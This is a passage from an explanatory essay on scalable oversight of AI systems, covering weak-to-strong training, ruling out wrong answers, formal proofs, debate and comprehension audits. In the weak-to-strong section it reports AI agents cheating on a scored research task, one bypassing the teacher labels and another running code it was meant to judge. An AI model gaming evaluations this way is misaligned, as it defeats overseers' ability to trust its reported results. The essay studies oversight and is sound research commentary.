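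Both proposals assume that checking each part is enough to check the whole. If a report depends on 20 parts and each check is right 98% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 67%. There may also be a flaw in how the parts fit together. GPT-5-mini's questions about gardening, for example, omitted the suspicious behaviour that people were supposed to find.

The evidence so far is discouraging, though it concerns simple forms of structured help. In the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half of them received a list of narrower questions to investigate, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Those with a list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without one. The experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the questions would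 help. An automated version, which split answers into facts and looked each one up, did no better than asking a model directly.

None of these experiments included the recursive step, in which evaluators trained at one level help people at the next. They show that the person or model dividing the task has to know which parts matter. This is difficult for a supervisor who does not understand the task.

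### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong training, researchers expect the supervisor to make mistakes and try to keep the stronger system from learning them. They train a strong model on examples labeled by a weak model, then test both models against the correct answers. They hope the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, so that even unreliable labels can show it which task to perform.

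Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. A model at the level of GPT-4, trained only on labels from one at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the difference between them, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts. Researchers usually report the share of the gap recovered:

Gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

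If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and a student trained on correct answers 80%, the method has recovered three-quarters of the gap. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students in the early research could surpass their teachers but trailed models trained on correct answers.

In April 2026, a team of AI agents nearly closed the gap on one task, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports that Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on it for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

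The results were weaker on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second-best method worsened coding performance. When the researchers tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could be noise.

The agents also had help that a weak supervisor would lack, because they could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct answers. They therefore used those answers to find a method, even though the method itself trained on weak labels. Some agents also cheated. One ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the results. Anthropic caught and disqualified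 these entries, but this required people who understood what the agents had done.

Another problem is that human teachers make systematic mistakes. If people consistently prefer flattering answers, a capable student may learn that preference. Collecting more labels may not help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites research in which adding examples from a weak teacher eventually removed the student's advantage.

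### Ruling out wrong answers

An expert who cannot identify the right answer may still recognise a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, might not know what is wrong with a patient but be confident that it is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right when nobody has the full set of answers.

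Their procedure requires questions with a fixed list of options, each belonging to a different expert's field. For every question, the researchers pick one expert at random and ask whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option. If the system makes a mistake on a question with K options, it has a 1 in K − 1 chance of having chosen the option the expert ruled out. This gives:

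Accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of the system's answers that experts ruled out

If experts rule out 10% of a system's answers to four-option questions, its accuracy is about 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. Ruling out one option gives less information than identifying the correct one, so in this example it takes about 3.9 ruled-out options to match the precision of one correct answer. With 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time, it takes 71.

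On a set of medical abstracts, the method estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% measured against a sample of correct answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, it estimated 10.8%, compared with 19.4%. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs outperformed ones made by hand.

The researchers in these tests generated the rejections from known answers instead of asking specialists, so every rejection was correct. Real experts make mistakes, and the formula magnifies the effect of those mistakes. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and 2% of the experts' rejections rule out the correct answer. The estimated accuracy falls to 66% with four options and to about 50% with 16. The method also measures only average accuracy, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust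 the next patient's diagnosis.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the clearest case of trusting work that no reader has followed. If a person or machine writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, readers can skip the proof itself, but they still have to trust the proof checker and understand the theorem's statement.

Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean, about 45% of the papers came with proof code. Someone has to check the other 400 or so by reading them or writing the code. A proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, including a sign error that a reader can easily miss in a long argument.

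People still have to judge whether the statement proved is the one they wanted. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. An author who forgets these conventions can prove a different theorem from the one intended. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is easy to prove but useless. Someone also has to check that the code proves everything claimed in the paper.

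This is a much smaller job than checking the proof, since a statement may take ten lines and its proof ten thousand. But it requires expertise, and the checker cannot do it. Similarly, a proof can establish that a program never writes outside a certain folder, but a person has to decide whether that is enough to make it safe.

### The person reading the debate

Most of these methods still end with a person reading an argument and making a decision, so the same human-factors problems apply. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing AI arguments, the raters' accuracy did not change noticeably, whether the AI's original verdict was right or wrong. The raters may have ignored the arguments. Showing both arguments avoided the over-reliance caused by showing a verdict with one argument, but debate is not a safeguard if raters ignore it.

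Extra time can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the freelancers' experiment, online research increased people's confidence in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, including among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Participants may have found support for some of the model's claims and taken it as support for the conclusion.

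Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as people who saw the answers, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment. A group this small proves little, but the result supports asking supervisors to form their own view before they see the AI's.

Debate is also slow. Each task in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes. At that rate, debating all 59 actions in a typical coding session would take nearly 11 hours. Supervisors would therefore have to reserve debates for a few important decisions.

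Reliable systems would make the supervisor's job even harder. Judges in debate experiments know that one side is wrong and that either could be. But if a critic always objected, someone supervising a system that is right 99% of the time would read 99 unfounded objections for every real one. Google DeepMind's critic rarely conceded by the end of its training, and a supervisor could start to ignore a critic like that.

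### What laboratories use, and a test of understanding

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The studies described here are consistent with that. Google DeepMind's debate training was a research experiment, and Anthropic's trial on its production systems produced no clear gain. The automated check in Claude Code uses one model to judge another's actions, but it replaces the user's judgement instead of improving it. But laboratories keep many details of their training private, so they may use some of these methods without saying so.

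Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that would test the supervisors themselves, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The people responsible for an experiment or a change to a model's training must together thoroughly understand its design, how it behaves and how they produced it, and have a good grasp of the findings.

A failure halts the work and any releases that depend on it. A team that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to change behaviour. They cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

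Random audits are better at finding a widespread problem than a single dangerous flaw. If nobody properly understands 10% of a laboratory's projects, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of including at least one of those projects. But a laboratory that audits one project in 20 has a 95% chance of missing any particular project. Auditors would also have to distinguish understanding from a memorised explanation, since people could ask the AI to coach them beforehand.
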